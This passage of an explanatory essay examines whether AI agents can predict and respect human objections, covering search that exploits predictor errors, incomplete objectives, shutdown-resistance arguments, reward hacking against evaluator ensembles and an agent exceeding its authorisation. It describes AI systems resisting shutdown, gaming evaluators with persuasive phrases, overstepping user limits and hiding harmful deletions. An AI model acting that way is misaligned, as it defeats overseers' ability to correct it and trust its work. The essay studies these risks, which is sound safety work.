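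The permission check gives his claim some support. It recognised the danger in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, without anyone having to list everything that makes a deletion harmful. But people disagree on some questions, as they do over account credentials, so a model could predict exactly how opinion divides and still not predict what a particular user wants.

One reply to Barnett is that the hard part is predicting objections to rare, technical or novel effects, where the agent may have no clear outcome to judge. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two technical cases in which Claude Code's check allowed a command that was exactly what the user had requested. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrote a source file, replacing the code with a comment. The tool was a compiled program, so its effects were not written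 in readable text. In the other, a command that was supposed to update a database also deleted three of its tables.

Any current model could predict that the user would object to losing three tables. The check failed because it didn't predict that the command would delete them. To catch an objectionable effect, an agent has to foresee it, recognise it as bad, and recognise that nobody has agreed to it. If it succeeds at these steps 90%, 99% and 85% of the time, it catches about 76% of objectionable effects. Perfect knowledge of what people consider bad would raise that by less than one percentage point, so Barnett can be right about the second step without the agent becoming much safer.

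A promising remedy for technical effects is to test the command first. The system in *Shall We Approve?* runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and then gives the approving model a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command even if the model hadn't read the program. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the program it needed. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as for that model without the report.

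A trial run would help much less with the forgotten backup. The agent would see the directory disappear, which it already knew would happen, but it wouldn't learn that no other copy exists or that the company may need the records next year, because that information isn't on the server.

Rare effects are hard to test for as well as to predict. If one overstepping action in a hundred is disastrous, a sample of 52 has a 59% chance of containing no disastrous ones, so a good score on such a sample is weak evidence about disasters. Researchers can construct rare cases deliberately, as Apollo did with its attacks. Even this is hard for novel effects, because scoring a prediction requires knowing the right answer, and people haven't yet formed opinions about effects that no one has imagined.

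## Does learned caution hold in new situations and against clever plans?

A predictor can do well on every case people have labelled and still have learned the wrong rule. This was Yudkowsky's second objection to Christiano's proposal. He worried that an AI trained to flag dangerous effects would learn some peculiar rule nobody knew about, which would fail the next time the AI gained new options. He compared this to how a particular pattern of static can fool an image classifier.

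People rarely come across such patterns by chance, but they can find them by searching. Yudkowsky expected the AI's planner to search in a similar way. If a planner looks for plans that the predictor doesn't flag, it will find both safe plans and dangerous plans that the predictor has missed.

### How a search finds the mistakes

Suppose the server agent can generate many plans for freeing two terabytes, and people would object to one in every 2,000. The predictor can't distinguish these plans from the rest, so it gives every plan a 0.05% chance of objection, which is perfectly calibrated. With the time losses used earlier, that chance is too low to justify a question, so the agent carries out the quickest plan without asking.

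If the objectionable plans are also the quickest, the agent will choose one whenever its search finds one. For example, shortening how long the company keeps its backups takes seconds, while compressing old files takes hours.

| Plans the agent compares | Chance that people would object to the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

The predictor is the same in every row. Its forecasts are right on average over all plans, and testers who checked it on randomly chosen plans would find nothing wrong. But the planner doesn't choose at random, so the same predictor becomes less safe as the planner gets better at searching. Christiano himself had described a version of this problem, in which a smarter agent makes its plans look low-impact.

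The result depends on the harmful plans being quicker. If they were no quicker than the others, the chance would stay at 0.05% no matter how many plans the agent compared. But ignoring something people care about often saves time, because the agent has one less thing to work around.

Designers can train the predictor on the plans that the planner actually picks. In the last row, people would object to almost all of these, so the predictor would soon learn to predict objections to suspiciously quick plans. The planner would then find the predictor's remaining mistakes, and the designers would have to repeat the process. Somebody has to notice the harm each time. That is tolerable when the harm is a lost folder, but it can't prevent a disaster that can happen only once.

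A handwritten impact measure is vulnerable to the same search. Yudkowsky's list of difficulties includes a plan that exploits some special case in the definition. He preferred an explicit measure because people could look for such cases beforehand, but they can do this only if the measure is simple enough to understand.

### Effects the agent has no concept of

The expected-loss rule adds up losses only over the effects that the agent considers. Suppose a court has ordered the company to preserve certain logs, but the agent's model doesn't include court orders. The loss from breaking the order then adds nothing to the sum, however large that loss is. The Lavaland robot had a similar problem when its classifier had no label for lava.

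Designers could add an allowance for unforeseen harm, say 10 minutes, to every plan. This would make the agent more likely to ask or do nothing, but it wouldn't change which plan looks best, because every plan gets the same amount. To improve that choice, the allowance must be larger for plans that are more likely to have unforeseen effects, so the agent needs some way to recognise those plans.

Even a test meant to catch errors can fail to reveal a missing distinction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that follows people's instructions during a trial period and starts acting on its own judgement only if its model has predicted those instructions accurately. Suppose people always choose the better of two actions, but the AI represents both as a single action and always performs the worse one. Its predictions will be perfect, so it will pass the trial and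 then do harm at every step. On the server, the two actions might be moving a directory to permanent storage and to storage that the company wipes every month.

### Objectives that leave something out

The damage from leaving something out of an agent's objective depends partly on how far the agent pursues what the objective includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with each attribute, but so does a function C that represents the use of limited resources, and a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the objective's value, which either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

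Their main theorem concerns the states that are both possible and worth at least u to the person:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose this set is closed and bounded for every u, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then pursuing any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually lower the person's utility to any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also proved the converse, that if the condition fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without this happening.

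Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but put only ad revenue and engagement into the objective. All four compete for users' attention, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
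|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system helps, because it moves attention to where it is more valuable, but then it moves too much. The final loss is modest only because nothing in this example can fall below zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, the true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers chose.

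The theorem assumes a robot that never stops optimizing its objective. An agent that has to free two terabytes may well stop while it is still doing good. The result is more worrying for an agent told to keep as much space free as possible. It is also more worrying when a planner searches hard for plans that score well on an objection predictor that omits something people care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies help, under further assumptions about smoothness and diminishing returns. One is to have the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the objective is a real gain. This result supports the idea behind impact measures, but the restriction can leave the robot with nothing to do. In the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so a robot that has to keep both at 7 can't improve anything. The paper also acknowledges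 that it is difficult to hold a large, unknown set of attributes constant.

The other remedy is regular correction. At fixed intervals, the person gives the robot a new objective containing the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the example, a little extra attention adds seven times as much value when it goes to ad revenue as to well-being. Midway, it adds the same value for all four attributes, so the person should stop the robot. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people correct it. If the robot might waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

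The two remedies work best together. In each round, the robot trades the most valuable attribute against the least valuable and keeps all other attributes fixed. In the example, it could first bring revenue and diversity to 5 each, then do the same with engagement and well-being. This reaches 20, the highest possible value.

Correction works only if somebody knows how much the omitted attributes currently matter. The operators of a video site can notice that its recommendations have become monotonous, but nobody will correct an agent for deleting a backup they have forgotten about.

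### Caution that ends too early

Correction also requires an agent that keeps accepting it. Russell's robot defers to people because it is unsure what they want, but a wrong prior can make such a robot certain of something false, as an earlier section showed. Carey used a simple game to work out what this could lead to.

An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person who knows the risky action's value advises the agent. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the agent values the bad outcome at +54. In 5% of games, the risky action is bad and the agent has the error. The agent then takes the risky action even if the person warns against it, because it values that action at either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1. These games lower the average result by 2.5. The other 95% can raise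 it by at most 1.9, so the person's average result is negative whatever they advise.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the agent can reach its goal by a route where the command isn't available.

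The designers could try to reward the agent for shutting down. If the reward is large, the agent shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what the agent expected to get otherwise, a tiny loss from avoiding the command is enough to make it accept shutdown, and a tiny gain is enough to make it avoid the command.

Carey's games use a sign error, but he says that with trivial changes they would show the same problems arising from a wrong prior. He wanted a small shutdown module that people could verify separately and that would work even when the rest of the system was faulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on a single objective. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. These environments include an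 off switch and an action that lets the agent replace its own rewards.

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more general argument, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about which colour that is.

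Suppose an AI thinks people have one of three sets of preferences and that people know which one. If it acts on the average of the three, it expects to achieve 4 out of 10. If it shuts down and leaves things to people, it expects 6, so it would rather shut down than act immediately. But it could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows what they want, and then achieve 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. If people's real preferences aren't among the three, the outcome it rates at 10 could be terrible.

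Making the preferences impossible to learn wouldn't solve this, because it would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI defers because it thinks people's choices reflect what they want, and if they do, it can learn the preferences from those choices.

Defenders of Russell's approach reply that people who shut an AI down can repair it and switch it on again, so the AI should compare its own plan with what people could achieve using a better AI. In the example, that might raise the value of shutting down from 6 to 10 or more. Defenders also share Russell's view that an AI can safely stop deferring if its prior included people's real preferences, so they attribute the problem to the prior and treat deference as a separate matter. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions under which such an agent provably shuts down when it should, including that the agent knows what the person has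 observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

The reply about the prior is correct but incomplete, because people want an off switch largely in case the prior is wrong. An agent whose deference depends on the prior can stop deferring in exactly those cases. An agent that clears disks is a long way from fully knowing human preferences. The more realistic danger is that, after a year of approvals, it might become certain that nobody minds losing directories with cryptic names.

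### Can several predictors catch each other's mistakes?

A wrongly confident predictor might be less dangerous if other predictors disagreed with it. Most experiments on this use reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an AI's output. An AI trained to score well on a reward model may learn to exploit the model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. A common defence is to use several reward models together, called an ensemble. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews these methods, designers can use the average score, the lowest score, or an average that counts for less when the models disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that also reduces the reward when simulated human raters disagree.

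Early results were mixed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles outperformed single models, particularly when their members had different initial training. But some forms of reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors. Later mathematical work helps explain both findings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against a proxy works well if the proxy is close enough to the true reward on average, and uses this to show why averaging several models helps.

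Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, examine what averaging can't remove. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 and a hundred are worth 1.98. Afrin and Shihab also prove that if a planner picks the best-looking of K candidates, the average amount by which the judges overrate its choice is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant bias. Here v measures the spread of the averaged error.

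In the server example, suppose every plan would actually lose people 100 minutes. A predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted loss. The table shows how far the prediction for that plan falls below 100 minutes on average, calculated directly from the bell curve.

| Plans compared | One predictor | Four, correlation 0.5 | Four, independent |
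|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 minutes | 24 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 51 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 97 | 77 | 49 |

With one predictor and a million plans, the chosen plan looks almost harmless. Four correlated predictors help a little and four independent ones help much more, but in every column, searching more plans still turns up larger prediction errors.

Disagreement among the predictors is a poor warning of errors they all share. Suppose all four underrate the harm of changes to the backup-retention settings by 900 minutes. Their scores are then the same as if such changes were 900 minutes less harmful, so nobody can discover the error from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding it requires an outside check or a further assumption. They suggest using two outside checks that fail in different ways, because with only one, an error in the check looks the same as an error shared by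 all the predictors.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble under long training. They trained a small language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it when an evaluator model, without access to the right answers, judged its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write statements such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

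They then averaged the judgements of four evaluators, three of them from different developers than the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way because the model found phrases that most evaluators accepted. Penalising disagreement between evaluators would probably not have helped much with those phrases, since the evaluators mostly agreed about them.

Giving the evaluator the right answer for a small share of the problems worked much better. With answers for 10% of them, accuracy stayed stable, and with answers for 1% it fell only slightly. So few may be enough partly because the reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability that the model's answer was correct. A trick that raises this probability from 90% to 99% gains the model about 0.1, but if the evaluator knows the right answer and the probability drops to 0.01%, the model loses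 about 9.1, which cancels the gains from roughly 95 successful tricks.

These results are encouraging for Christiano's suggestion of evaluating about 1% of cases thoroughly. But a mathematics problem has a known answer, whereas someone investigating a proposed deletion may also miss the significance of the backup. The results come only from small models on a single kind of task.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping an AI closer to familiar behaviour during initial training, as a precaution, could lead to more reward hacking when the AI later continued learning from its own outputs. The experiments used an ensemble of three reward models.

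### Learning to notice the unfamiliar

Plaut accepts that predictors will fail in new situations. He argues that training can't cover everything and that the training data often don't determine the right answer. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on counters that hold only mugs and ingredients, and then find a vase on one. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. More intelligence wouldn't settle the question, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

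He would instead train agents to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain, and then to ask for help or fall back on something safe. This offers a possible answer to Yudkowsky. An agent that has never come across backup-retention settings would only have to notice that they are unfamiliar and stop, without having to predict correctly whether people would object to a change. The same habit could protect a vase, a backup or a patient, so it might carry over to new situations better than knowledge about any one of them.

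The best evidence that language models can do this comes from a 2025 experiment by Plaut and co-authors. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools, and another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. In one version, the researchers told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

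| Instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The proprietary models gained 0.64 points of safety on average, although some of them also lost more helpfulness. A few general sentences improved behaviour across many different tasks, as we would expect if caution is a fairly general skill these models already have. However, simply reminding the models about safety might have worked as well, and the experiment had no comparison that could rule this out. It also used only one set of tasks.

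In a separate study of 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, Plaut and his colleagues found that models trained for chat were badly calibrated. Even so, these models tended to give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, and more capable models did so more reliably. For example, a model that always assigned 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones would be miscalibrated, but its probabilities would still show which answers to check. This suggests that designers could get useful warnings from a model's probabilities even if they can't take them literally.

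The evidence from unfamiliar environments is weaker. The detectors that failed in the video game with the misplaced coin included an ensemble. Plaut suspects that moving one small object is a subtler change than researchers designed such detectors to catch. Changing one number in the retention settings is subtle in the same way, since an agent may have edited hundreds of similar files. A planner that avoids unfamiliar plans would also have an incentive to search for harmful plans that look familiar, and none of these experiments tested that.

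### Predicting an objection and acting on it

An agent may also predict an objection correctly and go ahead anyway. Plaut distinguishes "trying to be safe and failing" from "not trying to be safe". He accepts that an agent with the wrong goals would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his methods to shape an agent during training, not to catch one that is already uncooperative.

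It is often hard to tell from an agent's actions which kind of failure occurred. In the stress test that Ji and colleagues published in April 2026, a coding agent that couldn't find the command for cancelling a job edited the job list instead, sometimes going beyond what the user had authorised. The agent may have believed that the user would approve, or it may have given finishing the task more weight than the user's limits. Researchers could try asking the agent, before it acts, whether the user would object. If it answers yes and still goes ahead, improving its predictions of objections won't fix the problem.

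Better prediction could make things worse. Training usually responds to the complaints people make, which may leave out effects they don't know about. An agent trained to avoid complaints can either leave the backup alone or delete it without anyone noticing. Deleting it unnoticed becomes easier as the agent gets better at predicting what people will notice, and then there is no complaint for the agent to learn from.
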